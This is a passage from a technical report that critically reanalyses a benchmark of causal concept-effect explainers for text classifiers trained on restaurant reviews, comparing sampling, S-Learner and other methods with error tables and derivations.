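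The models learned to use the concepts. Changing ambiance from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by an average of 1.27 stars and human ratings by 0.93. The same change for noise raised them by 0.75 and 0.72. For both BERT and the human raters, food had the largest effect, followed by service, ambiance and noise.

### Errors on the five-way task

The table gives the average errors for BERT on the five-way task, with the lowest in each column in bold. The random explainer, which subtracts one random probability vector from another, provides a chance-level baseline.

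| | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Approx) | 0.81 | 0.61 | **0.44** |
| S-Learner | **0.74** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | **0.59** | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random explainer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A different method scores best on each distance. On L2, S-Learner leads sampling by 0.07, several times the standard deviation across seeds (0.01 to 0.02). Sampling's lead on NormDiff is larger still. On cosine, INLP leads sampling by only 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the two are effectively tied. These standard deviations only measure variation from retraining the explained model, and a different set of edited reviews could shift the scores further.

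TCAV's scores are peculiar. Its vectors point in the right direction no more often than random ones, yet its L2 error of 0.82 is almost the same as sampling's. A likely explanation, inferred here from the scores, is that its vectors are close to zero. An explainer that always answered "no effect" would have an L2 error and a NormDiff both equal to the length of the true effect, $\|t\|$. For a short estimate $e$ with cosine distance $d$ from $t$, the two errors are approximately

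$$\mathrm{L2} \approx \|t\| - (1-d)\,\|e\|, \qquad \mathrm{NormDiff} = \|t\| - \|e\|,$$

so the gap between them is about $d\,\|e\|$. For TCAV the gap is 0.04 and $d$ is 1.00, which puts the typical length of its vectors at about 0.04. The true effects would then have an average length of about 0.82, some twenty times as much.

If this is right, predicting no effect at all would have matched the sampling baseline on L2. The reason is that L2 only improves on a zero estimate when the estimate is short enough for its accuracy of direction. Writing $s = 1 - d$ for the cosine similarity and expanding the square gives

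$$\|t - e\| < \|t\| \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \|e\| < 2s\,\|t\|.$$

At sampling's average cosine similarity of 0.39, an estimate has a lower L2 error than an estimate of zero only if it is less than about 78% as long as the true effect. But sampling subtracts one real output from another, so its vectors tend to be about as long as real effects. This lowers its NormDiff error but raises its L2 error whenever the direction is wrong. S-Learner has nearly the same cosine error as sampling and a worse NormDiff, so its lower L2 error suggests that its vectors are shorter.

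INLP's vectors also seem to be short, with a length of about 0.12 by the same approximation. INLP often gets the direction of an effect right but greatly underestimates its size, which would explain why its NormDiff of 0.73 is worse than the random explainer's. An auditor who used INLP to check whether a model relies on service could conclude that it hardly does.

TCAV's cosine error of 1.00 probably arises because its vector is the same whichever way the concept changes. If that vector has similarity $s$ to the effect of an improvement, it has similarity $-s$ to the opposite effect, and the two cosine distances, $1-s$ and $1+s$, average to 1. INLP doesn't use the concept's new value either, but removing a complaint changes the representation differently from removing praise, so its vector can still point in the right direction.

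ConceptSHAP did worse than chance on both L2 and cosine. Abraham and colleagues left open why TCAV and ConceptSHAP scored poorly on cosine.

### Where the ranking changes

For the other models and tasks, the L2 errors are less favourable to sampling on the finer rating scales and much more favourable on the binary task. The table includes TCAV as a rough guide to the error from answering "no effect", and the last column shows the best of the remaining four methods.

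| Task and model | Sampling | S-Learner | TCAV | Best of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way, BERT | 0.81 | **0.74** | 0.82 | 0.80 (INLP) |
| Five-way, RoBERTa | 0.83 | **0.78** | 0.85 | 0.84 (INLP) |
| Five-way, GPT-2 | 0.72 | **0.60** | 0.68 | 0.68 (CONEXP) |
| Five-way, LSTM | 0.86 | **0.73** | 0.78 | 0.76 (CausaLM) |
| Three-way, BERT | **0.54** | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 (INLP) |
| Three-way, RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | **0.55** | **0.55** (INLP) |
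| Three-way, GPT-2 | 0.57 | **0.52** | **0.52** | 0.60 (CONEXP) |
| Three-way, LSTM | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.53** (CausaLM) |
| Binary, BERT | **0.19** | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.51 (CONEXP, INLP) |
| Binary, RoBERTa | **0.18** | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 (INLP) |
| Binary, GPT-2 | **0.19** | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.39 (ConceptSHAP) |
| Binary, LSTM | **0.20** | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 (CausaLM) |

S-Learner has the lowest five-way error for all four models. For the LSTM, sampling has a higher error than every method except ConceptSHAP, and barely improves on the random explainer's 0.89. On the three-way task, the leading methods are within a few hundredths of TCAV, so by this measure none of them clearly improves on predicting no effect. Sampling reduces the error substantially only on the binary task, where its error is about a third lower than TCAV's.

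The binary task is different because most edits barely change the prediction. A review that complains about everything is still negative after an edit makes the restaurant quiet. In the human ratings, changing noise from negative to positive raised the share of positive reviews by only 0.08, compared with 0.77 for food. If TCAV's scores reflect near-zero estimates, the average effect on BERT has a length of about 0.30. We would get that average if one edit in five flipped the prediction completely and the others did nothing.

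Sampling works well in this situation. A real review with the same four labels usually falls on the same side of the boundary as the edited one, so the baseline tends to predict a flip when there is one and almost no change otherwise. The logistic regression in S-Learner produces intermediate probabilities, and CONEXP's averages include the effects of the other concepts.

This also explains why TCAV's NormDiff was good on the binary task but worse than random on the other two, a pattern that Abraham and colleagues noticed and said needed more analysis. For BERT, the three values are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.78, roughly what a constant answer of "no effect" would produce if true effects grow larger on finer scales.

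On cosine, the binary results point the other way:

| Binary task, cosine | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONEXP | **0.64** | **0.70** | **0.58** | **0.70** |
| S-Learner | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Sampling | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

With two classes, an effect can point in only one of two directions, so each cosine distance is either 0 or 2, and the average is twice the share of wrong directions. For BERT, sampling's average of 0.75 means it got the direction wrong in about 37% of cases, compared with 32% for CONEXP.

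Most of those mistakes probably involve tiny effects. If the model gives the input a 98% chance of being positive and the edited review 99%, the true effect is slightly positive. If the sampled review scores 97%, the estimated effect is slightly negative. This wrong sign adds very little to the L2 error, but the cosine metric penalises it fully. CONEXP avoids much of this noise because it averages over many reviews, although its L2 error for BERT on this task is 0.51, far worse than TCAV's.

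INLP's direction scores aren't good for all models either. On the five-way task its cosine error was 0.59 for BERT and 0.58 for RoBERTa, but 0.74 for the LSTM and 1.00, the chance level, for GPT-2.

### Is sampling the best method?

In the main text, Abraham and colleagues describe sampling as "the best method at capturing both the direction and magnitude of the effects". Their full results support the claim about magnitude better than the claim about direction. The table below shows how often each method had the lowest error, including ties at two decimal places, across 36 comparisons (four models, three tasks and three distances).

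| | L2 (of 12) | Cosine (of 12) | NormDiff (of 12) | Total (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 5 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| S-Learner | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| CONEXP | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| INLP | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CausaLM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling dominates on NormDiff. On cosine, which measures direction, its only three wins are ties with S-Learner. Abraham and colleagues describe the results more accurately in the appendix than in the main text, reporting there that S-Learner narrowly wins the most settings on cosine and is consistently the best on five-way L2.

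The weaker claim, that most methods cannot beat the simple baseline, holds up well. Against the six other explainers in all 36 settings, sampling does worse in only 34 of 216 comparisons. But S-Learner does worse in only 35 of its 216, so the two are practically level by this count. Neither needs access to the explained model's internals, and the more complex methods that do need it perform worse.

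Sampling is better for estimating roughly how strongly a concept affects a particular prediction, while S-Learner is the safer choice for the smallest overall error on a five-star scale. When the three distances are averaged, as Toker and colleagues do in their later benchmark, sampling has a slightly lower average for BERT on the five-way task (0.62 against 0.64) and for RoBERTa, but S-Learner has the lower average for GPT-2 and the LSTM.

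Some later papers repeated the result in a stronger form. Gat and colleagues write that sampling "outperforms all seven tested (non-matching) baselines". The original study had only six other explainers, or seven with the random one, and sampling did not outperform S-Learner in every case. In an appendix caption, Gat and colleagues name both sampling and S-Learner as the best performers, which is closer to the data. But they give the stronger claim as their reason for leaving the earlier baselines out of their own experiments, so their comparison of new methods doesn't include S-Learner, the most competitive alternative to sampling.

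Wu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the benchmark's creators, were more careful. For each model and distance, they compared their method with the best score from any earlier explainer. For BERT on the five-way task, the best L2 score came from S-Learner, the best cosine score from INLP and the best NormDiff score from sampling. They also call S-Learner one of the best individual explainers in the original study. Toker and colleagues say that many popular methods often do no better than naive matching, which is a fair summary.

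Gat and colleagues reproduced the baseline's scores with a smaller pool of candidate reviews and equal weight for each type of concept change. For BERT, they obtained 0.81 on L2, 0.58 on cosine and 0.45 on NormDiff, all within 0.03 of the original values.

### How reliable the edited reviews are

All these errors are measured against one worker's edit, but another worker with the same review and goal might have written something different. The benchmark contains 176 pairs of such edits. In 132 pairs, both edits have a majority star rating, and Abraham and colleagues report that most of these ratings differ by at most one star. Average ratings, which are less sensitive to a single vote, mostly differ only slightly. The researchers conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major effect on the final rating.

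That conclusion is reasonable for average effects, where the random variation largely cancels out. But the main metric scores each review separately, and many of the effects it measures are smaller than one star. Removing praise lowers the human rating by an average of 0.53 stars for service, 0.50 for ambiance and 0.47 for noise. A full-star difference between two acceptable versions of a review is about twice as large as these effects.

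This kind of noise raises the error of every explainer, even a perfect one, so part of the 0.74 or 0.81 in the BERT table comes from the references, but it is unclear how much. Someone could estimate this by running the explained models on both versions of each double edit and treating one as an explainer's prediction of the other. The published analysis compares only the human ratings.

Double edits also can't reveal habits that workers share. If everyone who receives the goal "negative service" writes an unusually harsh complaint, the two versions will be similar and both will exaggerate the effect.

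The size of the edits is another concern. Abraham and colleagues counted the character changes between each original and its edit and divided by the length of the longer text. The distribution of these ratios peaks near 0.28 and 0.77. They rightly take this as a sign that workers made real changes, but an edit at the second peak replaces or deletes most of the text. This is hard to avoid in short reviews, because if a diner wrote mainly about the food, removing those comments leaves little else.

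Some edits change more than the concept. One of the eight randomly chosen pairs that Abraham and colleagues print consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five workers thought that the second sentence did not express an opinion on ambiance, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown. But the edit reversed the opinion of the whole visit, and the rating rose from one star to five, whereas the average effect of that change in ambiance is 0.91 stars.

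In another of the eight pairs, the original three-star review mentions that the place is a hotel restaurant. The edited version has one star, describes the place as extremely loud and no longer mentions the hotel. An explainer that correctly estimated the effect of noise alone would have a large error on this pair. Eight pairs are too few to estimate how common such cases are, but the label checks would not catch them because workers labelled only the four concepts.

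Another concern is that models might recognise the workers' writing styles. To test this, Abraham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to identify which of the ten most prolific workers had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so individual style was only slightly detectable. The test didn't measure differences between crowdworkers as a group and the diners who wrote the originals.

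The benchmark also covers only one task. Toker and colleagues criticise it for its short, simple texts and for having just four concepts with no hierarchy among them. The direction of an effect is also unusually easy to guess in restaurant reviews, because the concepts and the outcome both measure approval, so better service should raise a rating. CONEXP, which uses no information about the review except the value of one concept, still reaches a cosine error of 0.72 for BERT on the five-way task. The direction would not be obvious in this way for a concept such as an applicant's age in a hiring model.

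Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but argue that sentiment analysis alone is enough to expose the weakness of current methods. This is reasonable for the methods that fail, because one that cannot recover the effect of bad food on a star rating is unlikely to do better with subtler concepts, at least if it was meant to estimate the effect of changing a concept from one value to another. Sampling's good scores are weaker evidence of how it would do on other tasks, since they come from short reviews in which four labels capture much of what determines the rating.

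## What theory says about the error of sampling

The sampling baseline uses only four labels to choose a stand-in for the counterfactual text, so its error should depend on how much the model's output varies among reviews with the same labels. A short calculation, original to this report, makes this precise using only the definitions given earlier.

### The error of a draw

Let $x$ be the input, $\tilde{x}$ its true counterfactual and $x'$ the review that the baseline draws. The error is the estimate minus the true effect:

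$$\big[f(x') - f(x)\big] - \big[f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\big] = f(x') - f(\tilde{x}).$$

The model's output on the input is part of both the estimated effect and the true effect, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The estimate therefore has no error if the model gives the sampled review the same output as the counterfactual, even if the sampled review is about a different dish in a different city.

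Now let $\ell$ stand for the input's four labels and $\ell'$ for the same labels with the new value of the concept under study. Let $m(\ell)$ be the model's average output on reviews with labels $\ell$. Each output is the average for its labels plus a residual:

$$f(x) = m(\ell) + \delta, \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = m(\ell') + \tilde{\delta}, \qquad f(x') = m(\ell') + \delta'.$$

The residual covers everything the labels miss, such as the difference between "superb" and "nice". Suppose that all labels are correct, that every residual averages zero and has the same variance $s^2$ (for a vector, the expected squared length), and that the draw is independent of the counterfactual once we know the labels. The averages $m(\ell')$ cancel, and the expected squared error is

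$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta' - \tilde{\delta}\|^2 = s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2.$$

Half of this error comes from the peculiarities of the drawn review and half from those of the counterfactual. Averaging the outputs on $K$ independent draws reduces only the first half, which brings the total to $s^2(1 + 1/K)$. Even with unlimited draws, an error of $s^2$ remains, because the average output for reviews with the right labels is not the output for the review this diner would have written.

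For comparison, take an ideal S-Learner that has learned the averages exactly. Its estimate is $m(\ell') - m(\ell)$, its error is $\delta - \tilde{\delta}$, and the expected squared error is

$$2s^2(1 - \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a text's residual and that of its own counterfactual. This correlation should usually be positive, since an enthusiastic writer stays enthusiastic whoever waits on the table. The enthusiasm raises both $f(x)$ and $f(\tilde{x})$ and so drops out of the true effect. It drops out of S-Learner's estimate too, but sampling subtracts an enthusiastic writer's score from a stranger's. Using the model's exact output on the input is therefore no advantage in itself.

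As an invented example, suppose the model predicts a single number of stars. Reviews with the toy review's labels average 3.4, reviews with the same labels but good service average 4.2, and $s$ is 0.5. The toy review gets 3.6 and its true counterfactual 4.3, so the true effect is 0.7. If the baseline draws a lukewarm review that gets 3.8, it estimates 0.2. S-Learner estimates 0.8. Over many reviews, the expected squared errors are:

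| | Formula | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, one draw | $2s^2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sampling, ten draws | $1.1s^2$ | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Sampling, unlimited draws | $s^2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ideal S-Learner | $2s^2(1-\rho)$ | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Partial carry-over | $s^2(1-\rho^2)$ | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The ideal S-Learner beats a single draw whenever $\rho$ is positive, but it beats ten draws only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.45. The last row shows an estimator that none of the seven explainers uses. It predicts the counterfactual's output as $m(\ell') + \rho\,\delta$, which scales the input's residual $\delta$ by the correlation $\rho$. This estimator is never worse than the ideal S-Learner or unlimited sampling.

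Going from one draw to ten should cut the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) by about 26%. Gat and colleagues measured a drop of only 16% in the L2 error for BERT, possibly because part of the error is bias, which all draws share.

### Where the assumptions break

The spread of outputs can differ between combinations of labels. For example, predictions probably vary less among reviews that praise everything than among mixed reviews. If the spread is $s$ for the old labels and $s'$ for the new ones, sampling's expected squared error is $2s'^2$ and S-Learner's is $s^2 + s'^2 - 2\rho s s'$. With $s = 0.6$, $s' = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, sampling has the lower error, 0.18 against 0.38, despite the positive correlation. A real S-Learner also has to estimate the averages with a logistic regression, which will miss some interactions between concepts.

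The benchmark also averages unsquared distances, whereas the formulas are for squared distances. For BERT on the five-way task, Abraham and colleagues reported L2 errors of 0.81 for sampling and 0.74 for S-Learner, which would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.17. On the binary task, the errors were 0.19 for sampling and 0.31 for S-Learner, which would imply an impossible $\rho$ of about −1.7.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's output is always 0 (negative) or 1 (positive). With the old labels 10% of reviews get a 1, with the new labels 90% do, and $\rho$ is zero. A single draw matches the counterfactual 82% of the time and is off by 1 otherwise. The ideal S-Learner always estimates an effect of 0.8, so it is off by 0.2 in 81% of cases, by 0.8 in 18% and by 1.8 in 1%. Both methods have an expected squared error of 0.18. But the average plain distance is 0.18 for sampling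 and 0.32 for S-Learner, a ratio of 1.8, close to the benchmark's 1.6. Sampling's lead on the binary task may therefore be due in good part to the choice of metric, since plain distance favours a method that is usually exactly right but occasionally far off.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the residuals average zero. This holds for real reviews because $m(\ell')$ is their average, but it may not hold for counterfactuals, which come from diners who had a different experience. If it fails, the squared length of the bias must be added to every formula for sampling above, and taking more draws does not remove it.

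### Order-faithfulness

For many purposes the exact size of an effect matters less than the ranking. An employer may only need to know whether a hiring model responds more to gender than to experience. Gat and colleagues define an explainer $S$ as order-faithful for two concept changes if

$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2),$$

where $S(C_1)$ is its score for the first change, such as service from negative to positive, and the expectation is over datasets. They regard this as a necessary condition for a faithful explanation, and Toker and colleagues later used order-faithfulness as a benchmark score.

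An explainer that doubled every effect would still be order-faithful. The definition assumes that the model outputs a single number, and it compares signed effects, so a change that lowers a rating by two stars ranks below one that raises it by a tenth of a star. It also applies only to expectations. In the example with $s = 0.5$, averaging single draws over 100 reviews leaves a standard error of about 0.07 stars for each effect. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, an order-faithful method would then put two true effects of 0.50 and 0.47 in the wrong order about 38% of the time.

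The first part of Gat and colleagues' two-part theorem concerns approximate counterfactuals, which are texts on which the model's output equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error $\varepsilon$ that averages zero. The average output on such texts equals $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')]$, so the average difference between the outputs for two concept values equals the CaCE. If the estimate of every effect is unbiased, the expected estimates are in the same order as the true effects.

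The second part concerns non-causal methods, defined as any function of the texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the concept under study. CONEXP is an example. For every data-generating process, the theorem states, a small modification of the process and a new model exist for which such a method gets some pair of effects in the wrong order. The proof constructs them:

1. Suppose the method ranks two changes correctly, and that the effect of $C_1$ exceeds that of $C_2$ by $d$. Choose $C_1$ so that no other concept causes it.
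2. Add a hidden concept $C_0$ that determines $C_1$. When $C_0 = 0$, $C_1$ always has its old value $c_1$, and when $C_0 = 1$ it always has the new value $c_1'$. A third value of $C_0$ covers the remaining cases. Choose the probabilities so that each value of $C_1$ is as common as before.
3. Replace the model $f$ with $f' = f + 2d \cdot \mathbb{1}[C_1 = c_1] - 2d \cdot \mathbb{1}[C_0 = 0]$, where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
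4. In ordinary data the two conditions always hold or fail together, so the extra terms cancel and $f'$ gives the same outputs as $f$. The method sees identical data and returns the same ranking.
5. An intervention on $C_1$ leaves $C_0$ alone, so the terms no longer cancel. Changing $C_1$ from $c_1$ to $c_1'$ removes the bonus of $2d$. The effect of $C_1$ falls by $2d$, which puts it $d$ below the effect of $C_2$, and the old ranking is now wrong.

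Gat and colleagues print the formula in step 3 with the two signs swapped, which would raise the effect of $C_1$ by $2d$ and leave the ranking unchanged. Swapping the signs back repairs the proof.

If service has an effect of 1.0 stars and ambiance has an effect of 0.6, then $d = 0.4$. Under $f'$, the effect of service is $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, which is less than that of ambiance, but every review in the dataset gets the same prediction as before.

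### Does the theorem cover sampled and generated texts?

Gat and colleagues take the theorem as a reason why counterfactual methods should beat the others. The theorem's first part does little to support this, because its conclusion is almost contained in the definition. Any estimator whose errors average zero ranks effects correctly in expectation. The argument therefore depends on whether a real method produces texts with that property.

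The second part of the theorem gives a reason to doubt sampling. The baseline uses the labels of all the recorded concepts, more than the definition of a non-causal method allows, but the construction leaves the joint distribution of those labels, the texts and the outputs unchanged. Sampling therefore returns the same expected estimates before and after the modification, and those estimates must be wrong in at least one case. In the modified process, every real review with good service also has the hidden trait that goes with good service, so each draw changes both. The same argument applies to matching, which also picks its texts from a fixed pool.

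Gat and colleagues restrict their methods to identifiable effects, which can be worked out from the causal graph and the recorded data. In the modified process, the effect of $C_1$ is not identifiable, because two models with different effects produce the same data. The counterexample therefore does not meet the conditions under which they recommend matching. It is also extreme, because the hidden concept completely determines the visible one. In most real data, we would expect at least a few cheerful reviews of bad service.

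Unlike sampling, editing the text is an experiment on the model, and it can avoid this problem whether the edit is made by a person or a language model. If the hidden trait leaves some trace in the writing, an editor can make the rude waiter friendly and leave that trace unchanged. This creates a combination that never occurs in the data, and running the model on it reveals the smaller effect.

Edited texts can still have errors that don't average to zero, because *RATE* found that rewriting by a language model introduces its own bias. For instance, if the model corrected the grammar of every text it rewrote, comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effect of the concept with the effect of better grammar. *RATE* therefore compares a text rewritten once, to change the concept's value, with a text rewritten twice, to change the value and then restore it. The unwanted changes cancel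 in expectation only if they are about equally large in both directions.

Mediators cause another difficulty. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder in a patient's message and told it that a cough can affect a sore throat. They print two of the resulting versions, one that left the sore throat unchanged and one that made it milder too. Either could be right for a particular patient, but the average over the generated texts is unbiased only if the sore throat eases as often as it would in reality. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may get this proportion wrong and suggest reweighting the texts.

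### When sampling is biased

In the simplest case, the draw doesn't match the input on a correlated concept. In the first section's invented example, good service is worth one star and good food two, and the food is good in 80% of reviews with good service but only 20% of those with bad service. Suppose the baseline ignored food and drew any review with good service. For an input that praises the food, the draw would have bad food 20% of the time, which lowers the estimate by an average of 0.4 stars. For an input that complains about the food, the draw would have good food 80% of the time, which raises the estimate by an average of 1.6 stars. Over all reviews with bad service, the bias is $0.2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.2$ stars, the same bias as comparing the two groups directly.

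Gat and colleagues tested such a baseline, which they call Random Match. Its L2 error for BERT was 0.96, compared with 0.81 for sampling with all four labels. Averaged over five models and three distances, the errors were 0.66 and 0.58 respectively. Part of the gap comes from noise rather than bias, because individual draws are noisier when food is free to vary.

Matching on every label can also be wrong, because holding a mediator fixed removes part of a concept's total effect. This problem doesn't arise in the restaurant graph, which has no arrows between concepts.

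Wrong labels bring back some of the bias that matching removes. Suppose a classifier mislabels the food in 10% of inputs, at the same rate for good and bad food, and the labels in the pool are correct. Among reviews with bad service, 80% have bad food, so most of the mistakes replace bad food with good. The resulting bias is $0.1 \times 2 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.12$ stars, a tenth of the bias without matching. Errors in the label of the concept under study also make the estimate worse, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) notes the same problem for its own estimates.

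That paper separates the effect of one property of a text from the rest of the language. It judges a description of the rest by its fidelity, meaning how much of the relevant information it retains, and by its overlap, meaning whether comparable texts exist with and without the property. Improving fidelity can reduce overlap. A fifth restaurant concept with three values would improve fidelity but raise the number of label combinations from 81 to 243. Ten such concepts would give 59,049 combinations, far more than the number of reviews, so most would have no example.

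Even with four concepts, some combinations of labels may not appear in any review. Gat and colleagues, who drew from about 730 reviews, note that sampling sometimes finds no match. An explainer that skips these inputs estimates the average effect for a different population, and one that lets a label differ brings back the bias from unmatched concepts. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. If the food and service labels usually agree, reviews where they disagree are rare, but those reviews best separate the two effects.

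### Concepts that nobody labelled

A concept without a label biases sampling if it affects the output and is correlated with the concept under study. Suppose a cheerful writing style raises the prediction by half a star, and 70% of reviews with good service are cheerful, compared with 30% of otherwise similar reviews with bad service. The sampled reviews are then cheerful too often, and the estimate is too high by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ stars. If cheerfulness were unrelated to service, it would only add noise.

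Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, studied this problem for regression. The name stands for Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer. They assume that the model's raw class scores are a linear function of all relevant concepts, $C_{\text{ob}}\beta_{\text{ob}} + C_{\text{un}}\beta_{\text{un}}$, where $C_{\text{ob}}$ holds the labelled concepts and $C_{\text{un}}$ the unlabelled ones. They point out that the unlabelled part stands in the way of an unbiased estimate of $\beta_{\text{ob}}$. The standard formula for omitted variables gives the size of the bias in a regression on the labelled concepts alone:

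$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{ob}} - \beta_{\text{ob}} = (C_{\text{ob}}^{\top} C_{\text{ob}})^{-1} C_{\text{ob}}^{\top} C_{\text{un}}\, \beta_{\text{un}}.$$

It is zero if the missing concepts are uncorrelated with the labelled ones or have no effect.

To remedy this, MCCE constructs "pseudo-concepts" from the model's internal representation $H$ of the texts. It removes from $H$ everything that a linear function of the labels can predict, which leaves a remainder $Q$ that is orthogonal to the labelled concepts ($C_{\text{ob}}^{\top} Q = 0$). A linear model then predicts the scores from the labels and $Q$. To estimate an effect, MCCE changes the label, runs the linear model and subtracts the explained model's actual output on the input.

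However, this cannot remove the bias in the coefficients. In a least-squares fit, which Gao and Chen specify, the coefficients of the labelled concepts satisfy

$$C_{\text{ob}}^{\top} C_{\text{ob}}\, \hat{\beta}_{\text{ob}} + C_{\text{ob}}^{\top} Q\, \hat{\gamma} = C_{\text{ob}}^{\top} f,$$

where $f$ holds the model's scores and $\hat{\gamma}$ the coefficients of the pseudo-concepts. The middle term is zero, so $\hat{\beta}_{\text{ob}}$ is the same as without them. If food has no label in the restaurant example, service gets a coefficient of 2.2 stars instead of 1 either way. The part of food that is correlated with service is the part that causes the bias, and the construction discards it.

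Gao and Chen tested MCCE on the restaurant reviews with three models, hiding each concept in turn and then each pair of concepts. They compared it with sampling, S-Learner and the causal proxy model of Wu and colleagues, a second network trained on pairs of original and edited reviews. The L2 errors were:

| Model | Hidden concepts | Sampling | S-Learner | Causal proxy model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
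| BERT | One | 1.52 | 1.10 | **0.98** | 0.99 |
| BERT | Two | 1.52 | 1.29 | **1.01** | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | One | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.99 | **0.95** |
| RoBERTa | Two | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.99 | **0.98** |
| Llama 3 | One | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.81 | **0.78** |
| Llama 3 | Two | 1.32 | 0.95 | **0.81** | 0.82 |

MCCE performs about as well as the causal proxy model without needing any edited reviews. With two hidden concepts, its cosine distance is also somewhat better, for example 0.56 against 0.60 for BERT. Gao and Chen attribute its lead over S-Learner to the pseudo-concepts, which they think reduce the bias from missing labels.

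MCCE's advantage could also come from repairing a weakness in their version of S-Learner. The original, by Abraham and colleagues, returns $m(\ell') - m(\ell)$, whereas theirs returns $m(\ell') - f(x)$, which is what sampling would give with unlimited draws. Suppose that good food adds two stars to a review's rating and good service adds one. Food has no label, is good in half of the reviews and is unrelated to service, so there is no confounding. For a review with good food and bad service, the regression's prediction for good service is one star too low because it averages over good and bad food. The estimated effect of service is then zero instead of one star, and for a review with bad food it is two stars. The original S-Learner would correctly estimate one star for both. MCCE also avoids the mistake, because its pseudo-concepts carry the information about food into the prediction.

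We can learn even less about sampling from the experiment. Hiding a second label should make the draws worse, but sampling's scores are identical in the two conditions, except for one cosine value for Llama 3. This suggests that the hidden labels didn't affect how the baseline chose its reviews. There is also no condition with all four labels for comparison. And sampling's error is the difference between two of the model's outputs, which can't exceed 1.41 for probabilities. Average errors of 1.52 and 1.48 must therefore be on another scale, perhaps that of the raw class scores, so they aren't comparable with the 0.81 from the original benchmark. The clearest sign that missing labels matter is that S-Learner's error rises when a second concept is hidden, from 1.10 to 1.29 for BERT.

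This experiment seems to have no direct follow-up, but later work meets the same problem in other forms. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain image classifiers by generating altered photographs of faces, and they require everything without a label to be independent of the labelled concepts. They warn that an image generator that learns only the label "young" may otherwise add grey hair whenever it makes a face older. In their tests, grey hair alone changed 32% of a classifier's "young" predictions to "old", so an estimate of the effect of age could include a large contribution from hair colour. Labelling grey hair as well can help the generator separate the two. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares the concepts that affect a language model's answers with those mentioned in its explanations, also assumes that each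 concept can change without affecting the others.

Some newer methods don't rely on a fixed list of concepts. *OCCAM* (2026) proposes concepts separately for each image, removes them one at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automatically tests many candidate concepts on a language model's yes-or-no decisions. For each candidate, it creates two versions of an input, one with the concept strengthened and one with it weakened, and checks whether the decision flips significantly more often in one direction than in the other. Because these methods change the input itself, they can miss a concept without biasing the estimates for the others, as long as the edits don't change the missing concept. They don't detect the missing concept's own effect.

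## Why sampling did well: proposed reasons and experiments that test them

Abraham and colleagues give three reasons for the sampling baseline's good scores. It uses the direction of the change, such as from bad service to good, it has predicted labels for all four concepts, and it runs the original model instead of training a substitute. Their description of the methods implies a fourth reason. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, while many of the benchmark's edits turn complaints into praise.

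They ran no experiments to separate these reasons. But the seven explainers have different combinations of the features, so the published scores allow a rough check. Wu and colleagues later tested some of the reasons more directly.

### Checking the reasons against the scores

The cosine distance depends heavily on the direction of the change. CONEXP uses only the old and new values of one concept in the review, yet it had a lower cosine error than TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM for all four models on all three rating tasks, and it beat INLP in nine of these 12 settings.

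The best test of whether the labels help is to compare CONEXP with S-Learner, which also uses the direction but adds the labels of the other three concepts. S-Learner had the lower L2 error in all 12 settings. Its cosine error was also lower on the five-way and three-way tasks, but CONEXP's was lower by 0.01 to 0.03 on the binary task.

Labels could help by reducing the confounding between concepts and by letting the estimate vary from review to review. Wu and colleagues tested an extra baseline that helps to separate these two effects. This explainer averages the change in the model's output over the training pairs in which a given concept changes, and returns that average for every input. When the pairs are human edits, which change one concept at a time, little confounding should remain. But for BERT on the five-way task, the errors were 0.80 on L2, 0.69 on cosine and 0.64 on NormDiff,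 hardly different from CONEXP's 0.82, 0.72 and 0.62. Most of the labels' value therefore seems to come from adapting the estimate to the review. However, the printed formula groups the pairs only by the new value. If the code did the same, the averages also mixed different starting values, which would make this explainer look worse than it should.

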